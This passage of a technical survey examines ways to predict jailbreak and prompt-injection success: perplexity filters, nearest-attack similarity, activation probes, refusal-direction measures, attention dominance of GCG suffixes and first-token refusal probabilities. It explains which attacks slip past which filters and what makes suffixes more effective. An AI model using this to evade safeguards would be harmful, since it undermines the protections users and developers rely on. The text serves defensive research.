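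Suppose a request has 20 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 3. Its perplexity is e³, about 20. An attacker adds 10 random-looking tokens that average 9. The average over all 30 tokens is (20 × 3 + 10 × 9)/30 = 5, so the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to e⁵, about 148. The perplexity of the 10 added tokens alone is e⁹, about 8,100.

The more ordinary words a prompt contains, the less the strange ones raise its perplexity. After 200 ordinary tokens instead of 20, the same addition would bring the perplexity of the whole prompt to only about 27, which is unremarkable. A windowed filter avoids this by computing perplexity separately over short stretches of the prompt, such as 10 tokens, and flagging the prompt if any stretch scores too high.

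Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, not what the text means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a small and old language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237, but "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The typo raises the score far more than reversing the verdict does, even though it leaves the meaning unchanged.

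Perplexity also depends on which language model computes it, so a threshold of 1,000 for GPT-2 has no particular meaning for another model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that scores from different models are not comparable, and proposes a simpler model that counts how often short runs of tokens occur in a large body of text.

### Filters for optimised suffixes

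The strings that GCG attacks add to a request usually look like gibberish, so researchers have used perplexity to detect them. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 GCG prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, particularly short phrases and prompts containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. Length helps because a prompt with an added suffix is long, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme scores are very short. On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

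Alon and Kamfonas labelled each prompt by the intention behind it, regardless of whether the prompt would work on any particular model, because they considered malicious users worth detecting even when they fail. These figures therefore don't measure attack success.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) recorded both whether attacks were detected and whether they succeeded. They ran GCG attacks on five small open models and filtered the prompts by the perplexity each model assigned them. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a collection of harmful requests without attack text.

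| Target model | Attack success rate without the filter | Attacks that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 0% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 12% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 4% | 1% |

The filter stopped the attacks on both Guanaco, where nearly all would have worked, and ChatGLM, where nearly all would have failed. It is therefore excellent at detecting this attack family, but its output is practically the same for successes and failures. The exact perplexity values above the threshold might still have separated them, but a table of pass rates doesn't include those values. The plain filter also had a considerable false positive rate, flagging about 6% of harmless instructions, and a version with 10-token windows flagged about 9%.

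*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the same pattern for injections. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an optimised attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also notes that perplexity scoring may require no extra computation in a service that already calculates token probabilities.

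### Fluent attacks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter on attacks that read like normal prose, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public forums, code repositories and datasets, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The filter used a sliding window of 10 tokens and five threshold ratios from 2 to 10. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

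The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds. A prompt's text is the same for every model, and a prompt that stays below a ratio of 2 also stays below 10, so the absence of detections means that 100 prompts stayed below the lowest threshold. Pratap and colleagues had also restricted the study to fluent prompts with perplexity in the range of ordinary text, which a perplexity filter is nearly certain to miss. They describe the boundary as inverted, with attacks scoring below harmless prompts, but the absence of detections shows only that the attacks didn't score unusually high.

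The difference between models is more useful for prediction. While the filter was in place, Granite 4.1 complied in 52% of records, Phi-4 in 11%, Gemma 4 in 5% and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.2%. The other two models never complied. Every model received the same prompts with the same perplexities, so perplexity cannot explain the difference.

It is unclear why Phi-4 complied with 24% of the prompts without a filter, more than twice its rate with a filter that reportedly detected nothing. The gap is large for chance alone. Pratap and colleagues mention another 803 records that were "filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without any score above the threshold, but they don't explain how this fits with zero detections.

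Even automated attacks do not always raise a prompt's perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined an optimised attack called BEAST on 21 example prompts. The attack raised the average perplexity of nine prompts and the maximum perplexity of only two. Perplexity also varied so much between examples that any single threshold would have produced many errors.

In some settings the signal reverses. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies an attack that plants documents in the collection a model searches before answering a question. It reports how well perplexity separates planted documents from genuine ones in three collections:

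| Collection | AUROC of perplexity | Mean perplexity, genuine | Mean perplexity, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (general questions) | 0.548 | – | – |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 0.760 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.197 | 20.1 | 11.4 |

In the finance collection, planted documents usually had lower perplexity than genuine ones because the attack produced smoother prose than real financial writing. A filter for high perplexity missed every attack there. A filter for low perplexity would have penalised the most fluent genuine documents and failed on HotpotQA. In the HotpotQA row, planted documents tend to rank higher in perplexity but have a slightly lower mean, probably because a few genuine documents with extreme scores pull up the mean of their group.

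### Attack family and attack success

Perplexity mostly identifies which family an attack belongs to, and it does so for only one kind of family. It can still appear to predict success because some families succeed more often than others.

For example, suppose a red team tries 100 gibberish suffixes, of which 80 work, and 100 role-play prompts, of which 20 work. Every suffix has a higher perplexity than every role-play prompt, but within each family perplexity has no relation to success. If one success and one failure are picked at random, there is a 64% chance that the success is a suffix and the failure is a role-play prompt, so perplexity ranks them correctly. There is a 4% chance of the reverse, where perplexity ranks them wrongly. In the other 32% of pairs, both come from the same family, and perplexity ranks them correctly half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which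 makes perplexity look like a good predictor of success.

If the two success rates were swapped, as on another model that resists suffixes but is vulnerable to role-play, the same scores would have an AUROC of 0.20. The AUROC also depends on the mix of attack families. With 10 suffixes and 190 role-play prompts at the original success rates, it would be 0.58.

Real success rates vary enough that the association between perplexity and success could reverse from one test to another. In the experiment with font sizes, GCG prompts worked far more often than the large group of other jailbreaks when sent to GPT-4o as text, but less often when sent to Claude as images. If these prompts had the high perplexity typical of GCG, perplexity would have been associated with success in the GPT-4o text test and with failure in the Claude image test.

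The meaning of success also causes confusion. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, states that prompts with lower perplexity succeed more often because defence classifiers are less likely to detect them. This claim is about getting past a filter, and it gives no reason to expect an unfiltered model to comply more readily with low-perplexity text.

Testing whether perplexity predicts compliance requires holding the attack family constant, which few researchers have done. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, within one automated attack method. It finds that a prompt's perplexity is a weak predictor of failure unless it is above about 100.

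The remaining evidence is less direct. Jain and colleagues changed the GCG search so that it also tried to keep perplexity low. As they gave this second goal more weight, the attack soon became less effective than sending the harmful request with no suffix at all. One might conclude that strangeness helps an attack work, but the search may simply have been unable to satisfy both goals. Their comparison of suffix lengths, with a fixed weight on low perplexity, suggests the opposite:

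| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed the 10-token window filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

The length that succeeded most often also passed the filter most often. Three lengths are too few to establish a relation in either direction.

Even within one family, the request behind an attack affects the result. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studies a method that sends variations of a request until one works, and counts the attempts each request took. Some requests took far more attempts than others, and difficulty varied smoothly over a wide range. Differences between requests could therefore hide an effect of perplexity or be mistaken for one.

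Other simple measurements of the text have the same problem. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025), a small study, found that longer jailbreak prompts succeeded more often on all the models it considered, while measures of wording variety had no consistent relation with success. But length also differs between attack families, because an elaborate role-play scenario takes more words than a direct request. The longer prompts may therefore have succeeded more often because of the type of attack they used rather than their length.

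The relation between an attack's text and its success can also change when developers update the model. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the complexity and toxicity of users' messages in real conversations stayed about the same over time, but the toxicity of the replies dropped in June 2023 and mostly remained lower. The study attributes the drop to model updates. A predictor fitted to earlier messages would have kept predicting the old rate of toxic replies.

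### Similarity to known attacks

The simplest similarity score compares a new prompt with a library of known attacks. An encoder embeds the prompt, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between that embedding and the embedding of any attack in the library. Averaging the few highest similarities gives a more stable score.

Such a score indicates whether a prompt resembles an attack. Forecasting success also requires a record of how often each attack in the library worked on the target. The forecast can then be the average success rate of the prompt's nearest neighbours. If the five nearest attacks succeeded 80%, 60%, 10%, 0% and 0% of the time, the forecast for the new prompt is 30%.

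An embedding-based classifier uses trained weights instead of searching the library. It works like a probe, but takes an embedding as input instead of the target's activations. The meaning of its score depends on the training labels. If the labels distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, the classifier detects attacks and will give a failed attack the same high score as a successful one.

Both methods assume that prompts with similar embeddings get similar results, which is doubtful given how jailbreaks are typically structured. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) divides a jailbreak into a template (the setting that seems to justify the request) and a payload (the harmful request itself). An attacker can usually reuse the template with a different payload. General encoders arrange texts largely by subject, so they may place a role-play jailbreak close to a plain request for the same information,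 even when the model answers the jailbreak but refuses the plain request. They may also place two uses of the same template far apart because the payloads concern different subjects.

### Embeddings and the construction of an attack

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, tested whether embeddings can reveal how someone built a prompt injection. They first developed a taxonomy, PIAtlas, that classifies injections by how they are built, regardless of the attacker's goal. It groups 34 techniques into six classes, including structural spoofing (formatting text so that it seems to come from a trusted source), obfuscation and social engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks. One of the two researchers independently labelled 300 records from the wider collection, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

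The researchers removed the payloads, embedded the templates and divided them into 33 groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, without using the labels. They tested two general encoders. One, F2LLM, accepts written instructions, so they also ran it with an instruction to represent how a prompt is constructed instead of the request it contains.

They measured how well the groups matched the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for groups that match the labels exactly. For comparison, they also grouped the templates by source benchmark, which requires no embeddings.

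| Basis of the grouping | AMI with the construction labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.26 |
| F2LLM without an instruction | 0.36 |
| Source benchmark | 0.40 |
| F2LLM with the construction instruction | 0.51 |

With the instruction, F2LLM scored 51% of the way from chance to a perfect match, which doesn't mean that it classified 51% of the templates correctly. A perfect score was impossible because the labels contain 631 different combinations of techniques and the algorithm formed only 33 groups.

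Without the instruction, both encoders matched the labels less well than the source benchmarks did. Damianakis and Psounis think encoders trained to capture meaning also respond to topic, vocabulary and grammar, so they group templates that look alike but work differently. The two researchers had already removed the payloads, so topic would probably interfere more with complete prompts.

Matching a familiar construction in unfamiliar wording is a harder test for a library of known attacks. Damianakis and Psounis tested this by dividing templates more coarsely, into ten groups, based on the instructed encoder. Within one benchmark, two templates with the same techniques fell into the same group 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Templates from different benchmarks shared a group only 0.3% of the time, even when their techniques were identical. They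 compare this with 15% for random pairs, but judging by the group sizes, that figure includes pairs from the same benchmark, which exaggerates the contrast. The 0.3% rate is still close to zero, so a nearest-neighbour score would probably miss a known technique in a new writer's words.

Damianakis and Psounis expected each construction to form its own dense region, separated from the others by gaps. Their results offer limited support for this. The k-means algorithm always produces as many groups as the user requests, whether or not gaps exist. A second algorithm, which detects dense regions and needs no preset number of groups, found only two groups in the instructed embeddings, with an AMI of 0.09.

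The test also doesn't measure whether any of the templates worked. Knowing that a prompt uses structural spoofing would help predict success only if the success rate of structural spoofing on the target model were known. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the same forgery may succeed on one model and fail on another. They suggest that red teams could explore one construction class at a time, but they haven't yet compared this with an unguided search.

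Attackers also change their constructions when they face a defence. In a public competition in which people tried to inject commands into an email assistant, 69% of the templates in a labelled sample used obfuscation and 76% used structural spoofing, compared with 5% and 35% in the curated benchmarks. A library built from benchmarks would therefore underrepresent what determined attackers write. However, only about 2% of distinct submissions across this competition and another achieved their goal, so most of the prompts that used these constructions presumably failed, and their popularity with attackers isn't evidence that they work.

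## Reading the target model's internal activations

Activations come from the target model, unlike perplexity and similarity to known attacks. The same prompt produces different activations in different models, and a predictor fitted to one model's activations can learn which prompts that model handles badly.

### Building a success probe

Like an embedding-based classifier, a probe learns to predict whatever its training labels record, so a probe for attack success needs labels that record what the model did. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built such probes for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

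The researchers first collected a mix of successful and failed attacks by applying 35 attack methods to each of 300 harmful requests on many subjects. The paper reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. The extra 300 may be the requests in their original form.

The researchers then ran each prompt through each model and saved the activations at the prompt's last token. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. In these models, one layer's activations at that token are a list of 3,072 to 4,096 numbers.

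Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, provide evidence that the end of the prompt is the right place to read activations, at least for GCG attacks. A chat prompt ends with a few marker tokens that open the model's turn. When the researchers blocked information from passing directly from the GCG suffix to those tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the path from the suffix to later parts of the text had much less effect.

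The best layer to read is less clear. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) reports that refusal is already readable in the early-to-middle layers of three models. Kirch and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly with depth, and Biroli's probes did best near the end of the network. For their main probes, Kirch and colleagues averaged the activations over all layers instead of choosing one.

Next, the model has to answer every training prompt, and a judge has to label the answers. This stage takes the most computing, although Kirch and colleagues needed only about 10 hours on one GPU to produce the responses, activations and labels. They used an automated judge called HarmBench and compared it with a second judge. Across different sets of responses, the two judges' success rates had a correlation of 0.82. But two judges can agree on rates and still label individual responses differently,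 and a probe learns from the individual labels. Nguyen and colleagues found with the translation attack that the choice of judge can change many labels.

The researchers then selected equal numbers of successes and failures, used 80% of these examples for training and kept 20% for testing. Their simplest probe is a logistic regression. For a prompt with activations **x**, it computes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **x** + *b*)))

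where **w** contains one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure looks for weights that give high probabilities to the successes and low probabilities to the failures. More precisely, it minimises the sum of −log(*q*) over the training prompts, where *q* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.

Suppose there are only two activations, and the fitted values are **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A prompt with activations (1.0, 0.5) gets a sum of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.73. A prompt with activations (0.2, 0.9) gets a sum of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

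A linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always classify those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on other prompts is informative. This applies to the probe for Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3,072 weights. The best attack on that model worked on 14% of requests and the median attack on 2%, so the dataset must contain fewer than 1,000 successes for it. After balancing and splitting, that leaves at most about 1,600 training examples.

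To score a new prompt, the target reads it once and the probe adds up the weighted activations before the target writes anything.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table shows the accuracy Kirch and colleagues report for test prompts from attack methods that also appeared in training. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Target model | Success rate of the median attack | Success rate of the best attack | Probe accuracy |
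|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | over 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | over 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | at least 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | at least 70% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | over 80% |

These accuracies are for balanced data, but real attempts fail far more often than they succeed. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on both successes and failures, and 4% of attempts succeed. Among 1,000 attempts, it flags 32 of the 40 successes and 192 of the 960 failures, so only 14% of the flagged prompts would work. That might still be useful to a red team, because it is more than three times the base rate.

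A probe can also score well by recognising the attack method. The best method against Ministral 8B worked more than 90% of the time, so a probe that predicted success whenever it recognised that method would be right just as often on those prompts, even if it couldn't distinguish the ones that succeed from the ones that fail. The same problem made perplexity look predictive in the earlier example with suffixes and role-play. Kirch and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing, but comparing them with predictions based on each method's average success rate would be a more demanding test.

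To test the probes on unfamiliar attacks, they trained ten sets of probes on the ten most successful attack methods, each time leaving out a different method and testing on it. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70%, and only a few probes exceeded 80%. Accuracy often fell below that of random guessing.

A probe can score below chance on a new attack method and still rank the successful prompts above the failed ones. This can happen if every prompt built with the method shifts the activations towards the "success" side, so that the probe predicts success for all of them and is wrong about most. AUROC would distinguish this from a reversed ranking because it doesn't depend on the threshold. In either case, the original threshold is useless for the new method.

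Ministral 8B was the exception, with consistently higher accuracy on omitted methods. Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without safety fine-tuning. The accuracy may be higher because attacks on such a model do not have to defeat a trained refusal in different ways, but Ministral also produced many more successful attacks to learn from. One exceptional model is not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

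The researchers tried two more flexible probes, including a small neural network, and found only modest differences in accuracy. The flexible probes were more useful for changing the model's behaviour. When the researchers shifted the model's activations towards those the neural network associated with success, the model complied with more plain harmful requests, and the opposite shift made it refuse more. The network had therefore learned something that affects compliance, so its failures on new attack methods cannot all come from learning irrelevant details. The researchers conclude that different attack methods exploit different features, but they allow that their probes may have missed a shared one.

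### Movement relative to the refusal direction

Simpler scores come from the refusal direction, which can be computed from harmful and harmless prompts without knowing which attacks worked. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study why some GCG suffixes work on requests other than the one they were optimised for.

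Let **v** be the refusal direction, **a** the activations for a plain harmful request, and **a′** the activations for the same request followed by a suffix. The researchers defined three measures:

- *Refusal connectivity* is **a** · **v**, which shows how strongly the plain request already points in the refusal direction.
- *Suffix push* is **a** · **v** − **a′** · **v**, the amount by which the suffix reduces that value.
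- *Orthogonal shift* is the length of the part of **a′** − **a** that is perpendicular to **v**, so it measures how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

Suppose there are two activations and the refusal direction is **v** = (1, 0). The plain request gives (5, 1), and adding the suffix changes this to (2, 5). Connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4. The value along **v** is still 2, which may or may not be low enough for the model to comply.

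Connectivity requires only one reading of the plain request, and the result applies to every suffix. The other two measures require a separate reading for each combination of request and suffix.

The experiment covered Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, the researchers optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They tried every suffix on the 99 questions it was not made for, a total of 990,000 suffix-question pairs per model. A Llama 3 70B judge labelled the responses. A research assistant checked 2,000 of the labels and agreed with 98.65% of them.

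All the suffixes in this design belong to one attack family, so differences between families cannot explain a relation between a measure and attack success, as they could in much of the evidence on perplexity.

### How much the measures explain

The 990,000 pairs are far from independent. Each question appears in 9,900 of them, and if it is easy to jailbreak, it will produce many successes whatever the measures say. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which has this general form:

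log[P/(1 − P)] = constant + measures × coefficients + question effect + suffix effect

The question and suffix effects adjust for unusually vulnerable questions and unusually effective suffixes, capturing differences that the measures don't account for. The suffix effect also allows for similarities among the 100 suffixes made for the same question.

Marginal R² is the share of the variance that the measures explain without these adjustments. For a logistic model, the usual formula is

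marginal R² = *V*(measures) / [*V*(measures) + *V*(question and suffix effects) + π²/3]

where *V* means variance and π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance that the model attributes to chance. Conditional R² adds the question and suffix effects to the numerator.

Prompt similarity, for example, is how closely a question resembles the one a suffix was made for. In the published test of whether suffixes work better on more similar questions, the coefficient of similarity for Qwen is 0.651. Similarity is scaled to have a variance of 1, so it contributes 0.651² = 0.42 of a total variance of about 8.8, or about 4.8%.

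| Target model | Similarity in the model's activations | Similarity in an independent encoder | Three activation measures | Three measures plus question and suffix effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.8% | 0.6% | 68.8% | 83.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.5% | 0.4% | 59.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 66.1% |

Similarity between questions explains at most 4.8% of the variance in success on any of the four models, and at most 0.6% when a general sentence encoder measures it. The relation is statistically significant on all four, but with 990,000 observations even a negligible relation can be significant. This counts against any method that predicts a suffix's success on a new question from its results on similar questions.

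The comparison between similarity and the activation measures is somewhat uneven, because all 100 suffixes made for one question have the same similarity to any other question. Only the activation measures can therefore explain why some of those suffixes work better than others. Still, adding similarity to the regression with the activation measures raised the marginal R² by at most 1.6 percentage points.

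Suffix push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna. An increase of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 2.9 on Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift matters less, and the sign of its coefficient varies between models once the regression includes the other two measures.

In separate regressions, connectivity is significantly related to success only on Vicuna, so on the other three models it would have been of little use for predicting which requests are vulnerable before trying any suffixes. In the joint regression, higher connectivity predicts a lower chance of success on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2. This makes sense if the model's response depends on where the activations end up after the suffix is added. When suffixes push two requests by the same amount, the request that started further along the refusal direction remains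 further along it.

The strong effect of connectivity in Vicuna may also partly reflect which questions the model refuses without any suffix. Vicuna answers some of the harmful questions when no suffix is added, and the 990,000 pairs include those questions.

### A good fit is not a forecast

The R² values measure how well the regressions fit the data used to estimate them. The researchers didn't test the regressions on held-out questions or suffixes. Overfitting is a minor concern with so few coefficients and so many pairs, but the coefficients could change with new questions or another attack family. The conditional R² is even less relevant to forecasting because it includes an adjustment for each question and suffix, which is unknown for a new one until someone has tried it.

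The chance of success can also be low even when R² is high. For a typical question and suffix on Llama 3.2, with all three measures at their averages, the fitted chance of success is about 0.14%. Raising the suffix push by one standard deviation nearly triples that to about 0.41%, but the attack will still almost certainly fail.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues came closer to testing prediction when they had Vicuna rephrase each question in ten ways and checked whether versions with lower connectivity were easier to jailbreak. Those versions were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Squaring these values shows that changes in connectivity accounted for about 0.6% and 3% of the variation in success.

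They also changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. The best of the six weights they tried for the push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, but too much weight lowered it below 1.38%. Suffix push is therefore a useful guide, but the suffix with the largest push is not necessarily the best attack.

### Comparing kinds of jailbreak

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found no clear relation between how effective a type of jailbreak is and how far it moves the model's activations away from refusal. So even if this movement predicts success among GCG suffixes, it may not identify the most effective kind of jailbreak. The study covered 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, mainly with Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

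They rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, then averaged the differences in activations across these pairs. They call this average the harmfulness direction and calculated it in much the same way as the refusal direction. They then measured how much each effective type of jailbreak reduced the cosine similarity between a request's activations and this direction.

Successful jailbreaks reduced it on most of the models, but the types that reduced it most were not the ones that worked most often. The "distractors" and "poems" types tended to produce the largest reductions. On Vicuna 13B, distractors succeeded 79% of the time and poems 33%, while "AIM" succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller reduction. On Qwen1.5 14B, another type succeeded about 96% of the time with what seemed to be a smaller reduction.

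Several limitations weaken this evidence against the measure. The researchers averaged the reduction over successful attempts only, so they couldn't check whether successes and failures of the same type differ. They also left out the least effective types, which narrows the range of success rates, and they compared only about a dozen types by inspection. Their result shows that the average reduction doesn't rank these types by success rate, but the reduction could still rank prompts within a type.

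Both studies can therefore be right. Suppose two types of jailbreak each work better the more they suppress the harmfulness signal, but the second type also gives the model strong instructions about how to answer. The second type might then need much less suppression to succeed. The measure would rank attempts correctly within each type but not across the two. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery similarly suggest that a model may recognise a request as harmful and still answer because its tendency to follow instructions is stronger. This could also explain why success probes trained on some attack methods did so poorly on others.

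Some of their other results suggest that jailbreaks have more in common than the probes imply. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it caused in activations, then subtracted this average while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. On Vicuna 13B, the share that still worked fell from 100% to about 2% on average. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left about 66% working. When they removed the harmfulness component from the average before subtracting it, about 48% still worked, so that component accounts for much, but not all, of the effect.

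But changing a model's behaviour is a different task from predicting it. Shifting the model's activations far enough towards refusal could stop many kinds of attack, however they work. To predict success, a score has to detect the natural differences between attempts, which may be much smaller and may lie in other directions.

### One direction or a full probe

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared simple directions with a trained probe on the same prompts. The attack was a prefill, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. At full strength, it made Qwen2.5 1.5B comply with 97 of 100 harmful requests, which left almost no failures to predict. Kwon therefore used a weaker opening, and the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29.

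| Score | AUROC for refusal against compliance |
|---|---|
| Prompt length or number of alarming words | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Probe trained to detect harmful requests | 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer |
| Best single direction | 0.73 |
| Full linear probe | about 0.85 |

The same harm probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.996, but it was much worse at predicting which harmful requests would succeed.

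Kwon obtained the single directions by subtracting average activations for complied requests from those for refused requests. The full probe scored higher, from which Kwon concludes that the model spreads its decision over several directions. The comparison alone does not establish this, because a linear probe also scores a prompt along one direction, given by its weights. The two methods choose that direction differently. Suppose one activation contains a useful signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The second activation has the same average in both groups, so the subtraction method ignores it. Logistic regression can give it a negative weight and cancel the noise, so a trained probe can do better even when the useful signal has only one dimension.

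The full probe's advantage over the best direction is also uncertain, because it was measured on 70 prompts. Kwon estimates it at 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.33. Kwon chose the best direction after searching all layers and the first four tokens of the reply, which probably inflates that direction's score. Some of these readings also require the model to start answering, so they can't be used to predict the outcome from the prompt alone.

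The full probe outperformed the difference of averages by 0.06 to 0.12 on all four sizes of Qwen2.5 that Kwon tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It had no advantage on SmolLM2, a small model that refused only 63% of plain harmful requests. Someone choosing a predictor should probably try both methods. The difference of averages is a sensible starting point when there are few labelled attempts, and the full probe is worth using if it predicts better on prompts it wasn't fitted on.

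A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt cannot detect a prefill, because the attacker's words come after that point and the activations there are the same with or without them. The probe can still learn which requests are more vulnerable to prefills.

### Attention to an added suffix

Attention is the mechanism by which a model transfers information between tokens. At each layer, the attention output for a token is a sum of contributions from that token and earlier ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of this output comes from the attack suffix at the last token before the reply. If **s** is the total contribution of the suffix and **y** is the whole output, their dominance score is

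*D* = (**s** · **y**) / (**y** · **y**)

The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the whole output is (4, 0). The suffix then has a score of 12/16 = 0.75, and the rest has 0.25.

The researchers tested how many of 741 harmful requests each GCG suffix could jailbreak on Gemma 2 2B. Each suffix had been optimised for a single request. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. For 350 suffixes, the researchers averaged the dominance score over a small set of requests and compared it with the suffix's success rate. At layer 20, the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). They found similar results on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

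A correlation of 0.55 is high enough to help decide which suffixes to test first but too low to replace testing. The score takes little compute because the model only has to read the suffix with a few requests, or even one. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the layer using ten requests that they excluded from later evaluations, so the result doesn't depend on choosing and testing the layer on the same requests.

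The score predicts how widely a suffix works across requests, but not whether it will work on a given one. Even when the researchers calculated the score only from attempts that the model had refused, suffixes that worked widely on other requests scored higher. A suffix can therefore score high on a request that the model refuses, because that request may still be too difficult for a suffix that is generally strong.

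The dominance score is also unsuitable for comparing attack families. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that tells the model to cooperate. A handwritten attack can succeed without dominating the model's attention, so a low score doesn't mean that the attack will fail.

### The first token of the answer

After reading the prompt, a model calculates a probability for every possible first token of its reply. Refusals tend to start with a few familiar words, so these probabilities can show that a refusal is coming. A simple score is the sum of the probabilities of tokens that commonly open a refusal.

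Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, avoided choosing those tokens by hand. They collected about 3,000 chats in four classes: greetings, thanks, ordinary conversations and requests that a model should refuse. For each chat, they recorded the first-token log probabilities. They then classified each chat by the most common label among the three chats with the most similar values.

Predictions from first-token probabilities were at least 99.4% accurate on five open models. They were 97.9% accurate on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 97.4% accurate on GPT-4o, even though those services returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. First-token probabilities are therefore one of the few internal signals of a target model that a paying customer may be able to read.

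However, the study labeled chats by the type of prompt instead of the model's answer. Every chat that ended in a harmful request from a standard collection counted as a refusal, whether or not the model refused. The collection contained no jailbreaks, so the study shows that the first token separates plain harmful requests from ordinary conversation, but not whether it separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

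Two observations suggest that the signal reflects the answer the model is about to give and not just the subject of the request. Some harmless requests lacked necessary information, such as one to translate a sentence that the user hadn't included, and their first-token probabilities resembled those of refusals. Kainan and Zychlinski also made the same request for a cake recipe with and without a standing instruction that prohibited it. The prohibition moved the probabilities towards those of refusals. Both examples show that a predicted refusal may have nothing to do with safety.

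The first token doesn't always show whether the model will comply. In some of the failed GCG attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues examined, the model began by agreeing and then refused. A model may also begin with an apology and then help. If the attacker uses a prefill, the first token is uninformative because the attacker has already written it. Reasoning models usually start with private reasoning instead of an answer, so Kainan and Zychlinski had to insert an empty reasoning section before they could read the probabilities. This changes how the model normally works, and it might decide differently if it reasoned at length.

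### Signals for prompt injections

Scores based on refusal are poorly suited to injections whose commands look harmless, such as a line hidden in a CV. A predictor for injections needs some sign of which instruction the model will follow.

TaskTracker, a method by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), records the target model's activations after the model has processed the user's task and again after it has also processed an outside document. A linear probe then uses the change in activations to detect whether the document contains an inserted instruction.

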